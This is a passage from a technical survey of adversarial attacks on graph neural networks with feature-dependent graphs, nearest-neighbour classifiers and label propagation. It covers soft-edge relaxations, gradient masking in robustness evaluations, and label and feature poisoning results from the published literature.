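where $\rho_i$ is the distance from node $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A pair gets weight zero, and so a zero gradient, if neither node is on the other's list. An edge therefore disappears when its length passes the larger of $\rho_i$ and $\rho_j$, and at that moment its weight is at most $e^{-4}$, or 0.018. Next to a close neighbour with a weight near 1 that is a tiny jump, and the exact gradient misses little. In high-dimensional data, however, all $k$ neighbours often lie at nearly the same distance. All the weights are then close to 0.018, and a node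 that loses one edge loses about $1/k$ of its total weight, much as in an unweighted graph.

### Rebuilding the graph at every step

The following procedure uses projected gradient ascent to compute a rebuilt-graph attack, with the Euclidean norm of the change to each node's features capped at $\epsilon$. Here $A$ is the model's hard graph builder, and $A_T$ is a soft version whose edge weights vary smoothly with the features.

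1. Start from a random $\delta$ within the budget.
2. Build the soft graph $A_T(X+\delta)$ from the current features.
3. Compute the loss on that graph and its gradient with respect to $\delta$, through the messages and through the edge weights.
4. Move $\delta$ a small step along the gradient.
5. Project: if a node's change exceeds $\epsilon$, scale it back to $\epsilon$.
6. Build the hard graph $A(X+\delta)$, run the real model on it, and keep $\delta$ if it is the most damaging so far.
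7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a set number of times, then restart from a new random $\delta$.
8. Return the $\delta$ with the best score on the hard graph.

A frozen-graph attack always uses $A(X)$ in step 2. Some evaluations then rebuild the graph once, at the end, to score the result. This accurately measures the damage done by this particular $\delta$, but the search for it ignored rewiring. The search may have pushed a node the wrong way, as happens with the neighbour at 0.6 in the seven-node example, or past the point where the node's edge disappears. A low success rate in this test is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust.

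Another version rebuilds the hard graph at every step but takes the ordinary gradient through it. After a flip, the next gradient is computed on the new graph, so the attack responds to the flip, and step 6 keeps it from discarding a good intermediate result. The gradient can't steer the attack towards a flip, however, so the attack crosses edge margins only when the message effect happens to lead it across them.

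Step 6 should record the number of wrong predictions as well as the loss. In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) attacked a few chosen nodes of fixed graphs without access to the model. Ranking the nodes by an importance score similar to PageRank raised the loss a lot but hardly raised the number of errors. Each additional node they attacked caused fewer new errors, so they added a greedy correction to the ranking.

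### Soft edges and the choice of temperature

For a threshold graph with threshold distance $\tau$, the usual soft edge is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$A_{ij}=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\tau-d_{ij}}{T}\right)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(d_{ij}-\tau)/T}},\qquad d_{ij}=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert.$$

The temperature $T$ sets the width of the transition. At $d_{ij}=\tau$ the weight is one half, and as $T$ approaches zero the curve approaches the hard threshold. Since the derivative of the sigmoid is the sigmoid times one minus itself,

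$$\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial x_i}=-\frac{A_{ij}(1-A_{ij})}{T}\cdot\frac{x_i-x_j}{d_{ij}}.$$

The last factor is a unit vector pointing from $j$ to $i$, so a move towards $j$ strengthens the edge. The slope is steepest at the threshold, where its magnitude is $1/(4T)$.

Suppose $\tau=1$ and a target node has ten neighbours at distance 0.8. The attacker wants to add an edge to a candidate node at distance 1.1. Another 1,000 nodes lie at distance 1.5, well out of range.

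| $T$ | Weight of the candidate | Slope of that weight | Total weight of the 10 neighbours | Total weight of the 1,000 distant nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 5.99 | 268.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.97 | 8.81 | 6.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 9.82 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.33 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000004 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| hard rule | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At $T=0.5$ the distant nodes supply about 97% of what the target receives, so the gradient is that of a model that barely resembles the real one. At $T=0.005$ the soft graph is almost identical to the hard one, but the slope is almost zero. The useful range is near $T=0.05$. For an edge at margin $m$, the slope is greatest when $T$ is about $0.65m$. If the attacker wants the weight within 1% of its hard value, $T$ can be at most $m/4.6$, where the slope is a fifth of its maximum. No single temperature suits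 edges with very different margins, so it makes sense to start with a large $T$ and lower it as the attack proceeds.

An attack has to be scored on the hard graph, which the deployed system uses, because success on the soft graph may not carry over. If the candidate moves from a distance of 1.10 to 1.01, its soft weight at $T=0.05$ rises from 0.12 to 0.45. That may be enough to flip the soft model's prediction, but the edge still doesn't exist in the deployed system. At 0.99, the soft weight is 0.55 while the hard edge has its full weight of 1, so the real damage can also exceed the soft estimate.

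A kNN builder has no fixed threshold, since each node's cut-off is the distance to its $k$-th neighbour and moves with the features. One soft version chooses $\tau_i$ so that the weights of node $i$ always add up to $k$. Write $s_j=A_{ij}(1-A_{ij})$ and $S$ for the sum of these values over all $j$. Differentiating the condition that the weights sum to $k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial d_{il}}=\frac{s_j\,s_l}{T\,S}\quad(l\neq j).$$

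The sign is positive, so when node $l$ comes closer, the edge to $j$ weakens. The attacker's gradient therefore includes the effect of one neighbour displacing another, which a separate sigmoid for each pair would leave out.

### Attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers

The best-documented attacks through a choice of neighbours target a simpler kind of model, the kNN classifier, which labels an input by majority vote among its $k$ nearest training examples. Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), a defence proposed by Papernot and McDaniel, runs this vote on the internal features at every layer of a neural network and adds up the votes. It also reports a credibility score, which is supposed to be low for adversarial inputs. Papernot and McDaniel attacked DkNN themselves and had little success.

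Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the counting of neighbours with a sigmoid. For a test image $z$, they choose $m$ training images $x_i$ and minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\alpha(\lVert x_i-(z+\delta)\rVert-\eta)\big),$$

with $w_i=1$ for images of the class that the attacker wants and $-1$ for the others. The steepness $\alpha$ is $1/T$, and they fixed it at 4. The threshold $\eta$ stands for the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. Recomputing it at each step would have been slow, so they set it once, to the average over the training set. For DkNN they sum the same expression over the layers.

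They tested the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, with $k=75$. DkNN classified 98.83% of the clean test images correctly. With a cap of 0.2 on the change to each pixel, the earlier attack lowered accuracy to 88.91% and the sigmoid attack lowered it to 17.44%. At a cap of 0.3, accuracy fell to zero. When both attacks were set to produce a Euclidean distortion of about 3.5, accuracy was 50.04% under the earlier attack and 0.59% under the sigmoid attack. The credibility score helped somewhat. Rejecting every input with a score below 0.1 would still let through 28% of the adversarial images made with the 0.2 cap, and would lower accuracy on clean images to 91.15%.

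In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead trained a small network to reproduce the share of votes that each class receives from the 75 nearest neighbours. The network is a single fully connected layer on top of the classifier's internal features. It is differentiable, so standard attacks can use its gradient. They used FGSM, which takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and BIM, which takes several smaller ones, both with a cap on the change per pixel. The success rate is the percentage of inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack.

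| Dataset | DkNN accuracy, clean | BIM success, plain gradient | BIM success, learned gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.89% | 83.20% | 94.03% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.35% | 82.10% | 89.77% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90.28% | 83.72% | 87.12% |

The plain gradient is computed from the underlying neural network without the neighbours, but it still fools DkNN most of the time. The imitator raises the success rate by 3 to 11 percentage points, except with FGSM on MNIST, where the rate rises from 45.10% to 71.92%. On an ordinary kNN classifier for FashionMNIST, it made BIM slightly weaker. Li and colleagues report that their attack on MNIST reduces DkNN's accuracy to below 6% with a mean Euclidean distortion of 1.49, while Sitawarin and Wagner's attack reduced it to 17.44% with a distortion of 3.48.

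These models are not graph neural networks, but the same step blocks the gradient, and the attacker can again soften it and then test the attack on the real rule. In a kNN classifier, only the test image changes, while the training examples stay fixed and each casts one vote. The attacker can set the weights $w_i$ by hand because it is obvious which neighbours help. In a feature-dependent graph, many nodes may change at once, and each neighbour sends a message that depends on its own features. Whether an edge helps the attacker depends on the whole model, so the attacker has to compute $\partial\mathcal L/\partial A_{ij}$ instead of assigning a sign by hand. An imitator would also have to learn how every node's features affect every edge.

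### Attacks that overstate robustness

Holding $\eta$ and the chosen images constant when attacking the classifier corresponds to freezing the graph when attacking a graph neural network. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) recomputed both every few steps. They also replaced the sigmoid with a ReLU to avoid numerical overflow, and restarted the search from several nearby training images of other classes. For $k=1$, a slow exact method by Yang and colleagues finds the smallest successful change, so we know how far Sitawarin and Wagner's attack remains from that minimum. The attacked classifier distinguished the digits 3 and 5 using 1,000 MNIST training images of each.

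| $k$ | Yang and colleagues | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 (exact, 30 hours) | 3.43 (1 minute) | 2.75 (5 minutes) |
| 3 | 2.99 (approximate, 11 hours) | 3.91 (1 minute) | 2.97 (5 minutes) |
| 5 | 3.25 (approximate, 44 hours) | 3.98 (1 minute) | 3.09 (5 minutes) |

The numbers are mean Euclidean distortions, and smaller is better for the attacker. At $k=1$ the 2019 attack needed 39% more distortion than necessary, and the 2020 attack 11% more. An evaluation with the older attack would have overstated the classifier's robustness. Because Sitawarin and Wagner changed several things at once, the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from refreshing the neighbours.

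This error is called gradient masking. The model looks robust because its gradients do not lead the attack to the adversarial inputs that exist nearby. Sitawarin and Wagner describe the local minima in their own problem as a mild case. They found that DkNN and two related defences could all appear falsely robust under a weaker attack, but that under the improved attack none was more robust than an ordinary network trained on adversarial examples. A hard graph builder is an obvious source of gradient masking because it removes the effect of edges from the gradient, and DGCNN's apparent robustness may have the same cause. Warning signs include a random search or an attack borrowed from another model that does better than the gradient attack, and accuracy that stays high when the budget becomes very large.

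### What a relaxation has to satisfy

A relaxation is a smooth substitute for a discrete step. Graph transformers, which let every node attend to every other, use quantities that have no gradient, such as integer degrees and shortest-path lengths. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses several relaxations. It requires that the relaxed model give the same output as the real one on every discrete graph, that it be continuous and almost everywhere differentiable between discrete graphs, and that it not need much more time or memory.

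For example, one of the target models, Graphormer, looks up a learned vector for each integer degree. The relaxed version interpolates between these vectors, so a node of degree 2.3 gets 0.7 times the vector for degree 2 plus 0.3 times the vector for degree 3. At integer degrees, it gives the same vector as the original model.

The second condition explains why a hard threshold defeats gradient attacks and ReLU doesn't, although both are differentiable almost everywhere. ReLU is also continuous, so the changes computed from its derivative over small steps add up to the true change in output. A hard threshold's output changes only at the jump, where it has no derivative, so the changes computed this way add up to zero.

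The first condition is harder to meet for a graph builder. Foth and colleagues attack the edges of a supplied graph, so their relaxation can interpolate between discrete graphs. But every feature matrix is a valid input and already has a hard graph. A continuous builder can't match a discontinuous one on every input. It can only confine the mismatch to a narrow band around the threshold, for instance with a straight ramp from 1 to 0, and outside that band the gradient is zero.

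Foth and colleagues also score their attacks on discrete graphs. After 125 gradient steps, they draw 20 such graphs from the relaxed solution and keep the most damaging. The attacks were mostly much stronger than the alternatives, and on a fake-news dataset, changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. A random search with the same number of model evaluations did poorly on graphs of Reddit discussions. On that dataset, however, an attack computed on a plain GCN harmed one of the five architectures more than the attack tailored to it. Foth and colleagues suspect that their approximation for this architecture adds noise to the gradient or makes the loss harder to optimise.

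### Edge gradients between 0 and 1

Even a correct slope can misjudge a flip, because the slope changes as the edge weight goes from 0 to 1. Let a target average $m$ nodes with mean $\mu$, and let $a$ be the weight of an edge to a further node with feature $x$. The mean becomes $(m\mu+ax)/(m+a)$, and its slope with respect to $a$ is

$$\frac{m\,(x-\mu)}{(m+a)^2}.$$

The full change from $a=0$ to $a=1$ is $(x-\mu)/(m+1)$. With $m=2$ and $x-\mu=1$, the true change is 0.33, while the slope is 0.50 at $a=0$ and 0.22 at $a=1$. In this example, an attack that ranks flips by their current slope overestimates the effect of additions by half and underestimates the effect of deletions by a third. The error shrinks as $m$ grows.

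In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) corrected for misleading slopes in a poisoning attack on fixed graphs. They preselected 64 promising edges by slope, computed the gradient of each at five weights from 0.2 to 1, and averaged the results. The average approximates the integral of the slope, which equals the loss with the edge minus the loss without it. With 5% of the edges changed, removing both the averaging and the preselection weakened the attack in seven of eight settings, by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points of accuracy, and slightly strengthened it in the eighth. Several of these differences are no larger than the spread between repeated runs. On these citation and blog networks, the misleading slopes therefore made the attack only a little less effective.

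Straight-through gradients have the same problem. The attacker computes the loss with the hard edges, then computes the gradient as if a sigmoid had produced them. The loss is therefore always the real one, and distant nodes don't contribute to the average. But the slope with respect to each edge weight is taken at $a=0$ or $a=1$, where it is least representative, and the combined gradient is not the gradient of any function. The attack can therefore step back and forth across a threshold without settling. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) uses a similar method to reconstruct a hidden training graph. It evaluates each guess on a binary adjacency matrix and updates the underlying continuous variables.

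Random selection is another way to handle top-$k$. In *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a "stochastic relaxation of the k-nearest neighbors rule", which gives every possible edge a score, adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and connects each node to its $k$ highest-scoring partners. Over many draws, edges that would otherwise narrowly miss the top $k$ are sometimes selected, and then they receive a gradient too. The scores in their attack are free variables, but for a feature-dependent graph the attacker could use $-d_{ij}/T$ as the score, so that the gradient continues into the features. The sampling adds an error term to their convergence bound, and this term vanishes only when $k$ equals the number of nodes.

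### Choosing the neighbours first

An attacker can also decide which neighbours a node should have and then look for features that produce them. For a single moving node at position $z$ this is a convex problem. The condition that node $u$ is closer than node $v$,

$$\lVert z-x_u\rVert^2\le\lVert z-x_v\rVert^2,$$

loses its $\lVert z\rVert^2$ terms and becomes linear in $z$. Every set of $k$ neighbours therefore corresponds to a region with flat sides. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) counts $\binom{n}{k}$ such regions, each described by $k(n-k)$ inequalities. Finding the nearest point of one region is a routine quadratic programme. Going through all of them isn't practical, since 2,000 points and $k=5$ already give about $2.7\times10^{14}$ sets. Computing the whole partition is no way out either, except with very few features. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor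 Classifiers* (2019) puts the cost for $k=1$ at about $n^{\lceil d/2\rceil}$ for $d$ features, which is $n^2$ for points in space and $n^5$ for ten features.

So the attacker has to guess a good set of neighbours, and a poor guess can make the attack much weaker. One of Sitawarin and Wagner's two baseline attacks on kNN greedily picked 38 images of one other class and moved the test image towards their mean. This left accuracy at 78.34%, whereas moving the image towards the mean of the whole class, at the same average distortion, reduced it to 5.89%.

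Moving in a straight line towards a chosen example isn't optimal either, although Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) state that it is for $k=1$. Suppose a test point is at $(0,0)$, a training point of its own class is at $(0,1)$ and one of another class is at $(2,0)$. The label changes after a distance of 0.75 along the line to $(2,0)$, but after only 0.67 along the shortest route, which is perpendicular to the boundary. Li and colleagues make the same objection.

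In a graph neural network, fixing the edge set also makes the frozen-graph gradient exact, as long as the features stay inside the region where those edges don't change. An attacker could pick a few promising edge sets and run a frozen-graph attack within each region. If several nodes move, however, the conditions defining the region contain products of unknown positions and are no longer linear. If the graph builder keeps an edge when either node lists the other as a neighbour, the moving node must also stay off certain other nodes' lists. It must then stay outside a ball around each of those nodes, which isn't a convex condition.

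### Attacks that use only queries

If the attacker can run the model but not look inside it, gradients have to come from outputs. One estimate adds random Gaussian noise $u$, scaled by $h$, and averages

$$\frac{\mathcal L(X+hu)-\mathcal L(X-hu)}{2h}\;u$$

over many draws. This is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of $\mathcal L$ over the noise. The smoothed loss has a gradient even where $\mathcal L$ jumps, because some of the noisy copies land on the other side of the jump. The scale $h$ plays the part of the temperature, and edges with margins much larger than $h$ still contribute nothing. Unlike the white-box methods, this one needs no soft builder, since every query runs the real system, graph construction included.

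A query attack can need many queries. Estimating the slope for each coordinate of a cloud of 1,024 points takes 6,144 queries for a single step. Using random directions takes fewer queries but makes the estimate noisier. If the model returns only a label instead of scores, most queries return the same label as before. A good starting guess therefore helps, and the closed-form attack of Mafi and colleagues could supply one. They report that it transfers almost perfectly between architectures on graphs with continuous features, though its derivation assumes a fixed graph.

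### Requirements and costs

| Method | What the attacker needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rebuilding, ordinary gradient | Model weights and the builder | Flips that the message effect doesn't lead to |
| Sigmoid edges | The same, plus a schedule for $T$ | Edges many multiples of $T$ away; successes that vanish on the hard graph |
| Straight-through gradient | The same as for sigmoid edges | Cycling across a threshold |
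| Random top-$k$ selection | Many draws per step | Noisy gradients when $k$ is small |
| Learned imitator | Training data and a separate training run | Inputs unlike those it learned from |
| Chosen neighbour set | All positions and the exact rule | Large $k$; several nodes moving together |
| Queries | Only the model's outputs | Query limits, many features, bare labels |

Random restarts help with any of the gradient methods, because a new starting point may lie on the other side of a jump, but they multiply the amount of computation. Soft edges link every pair of nodes, so with 100,000 nodes each step already computes 5 billion distances, which take 20 gigabytes to store at four bytes each. Ten restarts of 100 steps each require this computation 1,000 times.

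The attacker can avoid much of that work. If the attacker moves only $m$ nodes, about $mn$ distances change. If all nodes may move by up to $\epsilon$, no distance changes by more than $2\epsilon$, so in a threshold graph the attacker can list the pairs with margins below $2\epsilon$ once and ignore the rest. In a kNN graph the cut-off can also shift by $2\epsilon$, so the list must include pairs with margins below $4\epsilon$. These lists are short only while the budget is small compared with the spread of distances. Foth and colleagues instead optimise one random block of possible edges at a time, using blocks of 1,000 in their fake-news experiments.

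Approximate neighbour search is even faster, and deployed systems often rely on it. Brown and colleagues built their graphs this way, and Sitawarin and Wagner used hashing for DkNN. Such a search sometimes misses a true neighbour, so an attack that succeeds on the exact graph can fail on the graph the system builds. The final score should be computed using the system's own search, with the same settings.

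## Poisoning the data from which a similarity graph is built

Label propagation, the standard method of graph-based semi-supervised learning, uses features only to build its graph. Changing a training point's features can therefore affect predictions only by changing the edges, and an attack that changed features while keeping the graph fixed would have no effect. This makes label propagation a convenient model for studying how poisoned features act through the edges.

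### How labels spread

Semi-supervised learning is for data where labels are scarce, such as 50 labelled images among thousands of unlabelled ones. Label propagation turns every image into a node and computes Gaussian weights $S_{ij}=\exp(-\gamma\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2)$, where $\gamma=1/\sigma^2$ and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. The known labels $y_l$ are $+1$ or $-1$. The method gives each unlabelled node a value $\hat y_i$ so as to minimise

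$$\frac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}(\hat y_i-\hat y_j)^2,$$

while the labelled nodes keep their labels. At the minimum, each unlabelled node's value is the weighted average of all the other nodes' values. Solving these equations together gives

$$\hat y_u=(D_{uu}-S_{uu})^{-1}S_{ul}\,y_l=K\,y_l.$$

Here $S_{uu}$ holds the weights among unlabelled nodes, $S_{ul}$ holds those between unlabelled and labelled nodes, and the diagonal matrix $D_{uu}$ holds each unlabelled node's total weight. The sign of $\hat y_i$ gives the predicted class.

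Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, interpret the solution as a random walk. A walker starts at an unlabelled node, follows edges with probability proportional to their weights, and stops at the first labelled node it reaches. $K_{ij}$ is the probability that a walker from $i$ stops at $j$. The rows of $K$ sum to one, so each prediction is a weighted average of the known labels. The inverse exists only if every connected part of the graph contains a labelled node. Gaussian weights guarantee this because they link every pair of nodes. In a threshold graph, an attacker could violate this condition by moving a labelled point away from its neighbours.

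Label poisoning changes $y_l$ and leaves $K$ alone, whereas feature poisoning changes $K$ and leaves $y_l$ alone.

### Moving one labelled point

An attacker who moves a labelled point $p$ changes row $p$ and column $p$ of $S$. In the formula for $\hat y_u$, this alters one column of $S_{ul}$ and the diagonal of $D_{uu}$, but not $S_{uu}$. Because the formula contains a matrix inverse, the change affects every prediction.

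Suppose a positive point is at 0, a negative point is at 4, and two unlabelled points are at 1.2 and 1.8. With $\gamma=1$, the unlabelled points get values of 0.94 and 0.93, so both predictions are positive. If the attacker moves the negative point to 2.8, the values become $-0.08$ and $-0.35$, and both predictions become negative. The point at 1.2 is still closer to the positive point, with a weight of 0.237 against 0.077 for the negative one. Its prediction changes because it is strongly linked to the point at 1.8, and that point's weight to the negative point has risen from 0.008 to 0.368.

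To find the gradient, write $G$ for $(D_{uu}-S_{uu})^{-1}$ and differentiate the equation $(D_{uu}-S_{uu})\hat y_u=S_{ul}y_l$. A small change $dS_{ip}$ adds $\hat y_i\,dS_{ip}$ to the left side and $y_p\,dS_{ip}$ to the right, so

$$d\hat y_j=\sum_{i\in u}G_{ji}\,(y_p-\hat y_i)\,dS_{ip}.$$

Inserting the derivative of the Gaussian weight gives

$$\frac{\partial\hat y_j}{\partial x_p}=2\gamma\sum_{i\in u}G_{ji}\,S_{ip}\,(y_p-\hat y_i)\,(x_i-x_p).$$

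Moving $p$ towards node $i$ shifts $\hat y_i$ towards $p$'s label, and $G_{ji}$ determines how much of that change reaches node $j$. The effect is large when $p$ and $i$ are close enough for the edge between them to have substantial weight and $i$ currently has the opposite label to $p$.

In the example, the value at 1.2 initially changes by 0.24 per unit of movement, and 94% of this change comes through the point at 1.8. Extrapolating that rate over the full move of 1.2 gives 0.66, but the true value is $-0.08$, because the weights rise steeply as the negative point approaches.

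An attacker who can change an unlabelled point $q$ alters a row and column of $S_{uu}$ as well. The gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial\hat y_j}{\partial x_q}=2\gamma\sum_{i\neq q}(G_{jq}-G_{ji})\,S_{iq}\,(\hat y_i-\hat y_q)\,(x_i-x_q),$$

where the sum runs over all other nodes, $\hat y_i=y_i$ for labelled ones, and $G_{ji}=0$ for them. The attacker doesn't need to compute all of $G$. Solving one extra linear system with the matrix $D_{uu}-S_{uu}$ gives the gradient of the attacker's loss for every point at once.

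### The unified poisoning framework

Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, combine label and feature poisoning in one objective. The attacker adds $\delta_y$ to the known labels or $\Delta_x$ to the features of the labelled points, but not both, and maximises

$$\frac12\big\lVert g\big(K'(y_l+\delta_y)\big)-h(y_u)\big\rVert^2,$$

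where $K'$ is $K$ rebuilt from the changed features. For classification, $g$ takes the sign, and for regression, which predicts a number, it does nothing. The function $h$ gives the true labels of the unlabelled points if the attacker knows them, and otherwise the predictions made before the attack. In the basic version the attacker also knows all the features, the algorithm and $\gamma$. Because the objective recomputes the graph, its feature version is a rebuilt-graph attack.

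For regression, the budget caps the Euclidean norm of $\delta_y$. If the attacker doesn't know the true labels, the best $\delta_y$ points along the top right-singular vector of $K$, the direction that $K$ amplifies most. If the attacker knows them, the problem is no longer convex, but Liu and colleagues prove that a gradient method with a suitable starting point finds the global optimum.

For classification, the attacker can flip a limited number of labels. A greedy search flips the label that does the most damage at each step. A second method gives every label a probability of being flipped, optimises these probabilities using a smooth approximation, and flips the labels with the highest probabilities. On rcv1, a collection of news texts, the second method found better attacks than the greedy search when more flips were allowed.

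The feature attack limits how many labelled points the attacker changes. A strict limit on this number is hard to optimise, so Liu and colleagues use a group-lasso penalty, $\lambda\sum_i\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2$, where $\Delta_i$ is the change to point $i$. After each gradient step of size $\eta$, the method replaces $\Delta_i$ with

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2}\right)\Delta_i.$$

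This shortens every change by $\eta\lambda$, or sets it to zero if it was shorter than that. With $\eta\lambda=0.1$, a change of length 1 shrinks to 0.9, and one of length 0.05 becomes zero. A larger $\lambda$ therefore concentrates the attack on fewer points, but the penalty doesn't set their exact number or limit how far each can move.

| Dataset and task | What the attacker changes | Reported effect |
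|---|---|---|
| cadata, regression, 8,000 points with 8 features | Labels, by a total norm of 3 | Error (RMSE) rises from 0.2 to 0.3 |
| mnist17, digits 1 and 7, 780 features | 3 labels | Accuracy falls from 98.46% to 50% |
| rcv1, two classes of text, 47,236 features | About 30 of 1,000 labels | Error rises to about 50% |
| mnist17 | Features, with the group-lasso penalty | Sizes of the changes only; no error rate |

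The label change on cadata is about 8% of the norm of the labels, which Liu and colleagues scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They also attacked a fourth dataset, E2006, a regression task with 150,360 features. Having more labelled points made the models harder to poison, and hiding the true labels of the unlabelled points hardly weakened the attack. For mnist17, the paper's abstract gives an even lower figure than the table, with two flips among 50 labels producing an error of around 50%.

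All the reported damage comes from changing labels, which leaves the graph as it was. The feature attack is well defined, but the only result for it is a plot of how much each point was changed, which doesn't measure the harm done. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, likewise noted that it formulates the problem generally but concentrates on the labels.

Liu and colleagues also extend the label attack to manifold regularisation, which trains an ordinary model with a penalty for giving similar points different outputs. The attack was about as effective on new points as on the unlabelled points used in training. Poisoning features rather than labels would affect this model both through the graph and through its direct inputs.

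### Flipping influential labels

Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, rule out changes to the features, so their attack leaves $K$ unchanged. They look for labelled points whose labels determine many predictions. For each unlabelled point, they compare the normalised weights of its direct links to the labelled points. If one labelled point accounts for more than half of the total weight, it is a major influencer of that unlabelled point. The attack ranks labelled points by how many unlabelled points they influence in this way, then flips the labels of the highest-ranked points.

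The attacker sees the features and the known labels. It doesn't need the true labels of the unlabelled points or know which learning algorithm the victim will use. The next table shows the error rates of label propagation when 5% of the points have labels. "Greedy" and "probabilistic" are the two methods of Liu and colleagues, which Franci and colleagues ran with the original code.

| Dataset | No attack | Labels flipped | Influence | Greedy | Probabilistic |
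|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1, 7) | 1.25% | 5% | 16.22% | 3.04% | 5.41% |
| | | 20% | 43.98% | 3.04% | 19.46% |
| CIFAR-10 (cat, ship) | 19.12% | 5% | 33.62% | 26.15% | 21.90% |
| | | 20% | 66.29% | 28.90% | 31.90% |
| rcv1 | 11.66% | 5% | 22.22% | 19.53% | 19.66% |
| | | 20% | 42.37% | 38.77% | 39.85% |

The influence attack also took less time than either alternative, but it was not always stronger when the victim trained another classifier on the inferred labels. The probabilistic method usually did more damage to a random forest on rcv1.

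The MNIST results are hard to reconcile with those of Liu and colleagues, who reached an error of about 50% by flipping only five of 1,000 labels. Franci and colleagues flipped about 32 of 650 labels with the same greedy method and got an error of 3.04%, and quadrupling the budget made no difference. The datasets may not be identical, since Liu and colleagues list 26,014 images of 1s and 7s, exactly twice the 13,007 that Franci and colleagues use. Liu and colleagues also chose the bandwidth by validation, whereas Franci and colleagues used a software library's default.

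Franci and colleagues recommend checking the labels of the most influential points before training. Rechecking a third as many labels as the attacker had flipped roughly halved the error on average. With 15% of CIFAR-10 labelled and a tenth of those labels flipped, it lowered the error from 37.98% to 23.17%, whereas using the same effort to label new points lowered it only to 36.35%. Correcting labels doesn't help against poisoned features, because a moved point may have the right label, but the point's influence score may still reveal it. In the four-point example, the poisoning makes the negative point a major influencer of the unlabelled point at 1.8, when before it was a major influencer of neither unlabelled point. The score doesn't reflect the indirect effect on the point at 1.2, whose predicted label flips while the positive point is still its major influencer.

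### Bandwidth and tuning

The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how far a labelled point's influence reaches. The next table repeats the four-point example for three bandwidths. The slope is the rate at which the value at 1.2 changes when the negative point starts to move from 4.

| $\sigma$ | Values before | Values after the move to 2.8 | Smallest move that flips both | Initial slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
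| 0.5 | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.69, −0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00004 |
| 1 | 0.94, 0.93 | −0.08, −0.35 | 1.11 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.37 | 0.02, −0.15 | 1.25 | 0.44 |

The attacker needs the smallest move when the bandwidth $\sigma$ is narrowest, but the initial slope is then almost zero, so a gradient attack could stall. To avoid this, the attacker can start with a larger $\sigma$ and then lower it, as with the temperature of a soft edge.

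At the other extreme, as $\sigma$ grows without limit, all weights approach 1 and every prediction approaches the average of the known labels. Feature poisoning then has no effect, but label poisoning still does, since flipping two positive labels out of 50 lowers every prediction by 0.08. If all the predictions are close to zero, this shift can put nearly every point in the same class, which gives an error of about 50% when the two classes are similar in size.

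This might explain why Liu and colleagues needed so few flips on mnist17, though they don't report how the predictions were distributed. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar imbalance without any attack when they classified the digits 1 and 2. Most values lay near one extreme, so simple thresholding put most images in one class. Rescaling the values to match the expected class proportions improved accuracy substantially. The same correction should counteract an attack that shifts all predictions together.

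The attacker may not know the victim's bandwidth, so Liu and colleagues tested label poisoning on cadata with incorrect values of $\gamma$. When the attacker used an eighth of the true $\gamma$, which made the bandwidth too wide, the resulting RMSE was 0.218, compared with 0.223 for the true $\gamma$. Overestimating $\gamma$ weakened the attack more, because the nodes then seemed almost isolated from one another.

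In that experiment the victim's bandwidth stays fixed, but a real victim may tune it on the poisoned data. One rule of thumb connects points in order of distance until an edge would join two groups with different labels, then sets $\sigma$ to a third of that edge's length. In the example, this edge initially runs from 1.8 to 4, so $\sigma$ is 0.73. After the attack it runs from 0 to 1.2, and $\sigma$ falls to 0.40. The poisoned values would be $-0.29$ and $-0.45$ with the old bandwidth, but both are $-0.88$ with the new one, so tuning makes the wrong predictions more confident.

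Zhu and colleagues tune the bandwidth by minimising the average entropy of the predictions, which is low when the predicted values are close to either label. Low entropy therefore indicates confident predictions, whether or not they are correct. Of the three bandwidths in the table, this method would lead the victim to use 0.5 after the attack, the one with the most confident errors. A victim with trusted labels for validation could avoid that choice.

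### Models that learn their graph

Zhu and colleagues also learn a separate bandwidth $\sigma_d$ for each feature $d$:

$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\sum_d\frac{(x_{id}-x_{jd})^2}{\sigma_d^2}\right).$$

If $\sigma_d$ becomes very large, feature $d$ no longer affects the graph. An attacker can change the data so that the model learns a very large $\sigma_d$ for a useful feature, which alters the edges even between points that the attacker did not modify.

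An attack has to include this effect in its gradient. Let $\psi$ be the parameters of the graph builder, $C(\psi,X)$ the quantity that training minimises, and $\psi^*$ the result. Since $\partial C/\partial\psi=0$ at the minimum, differentiating this condition with respect to the features gives

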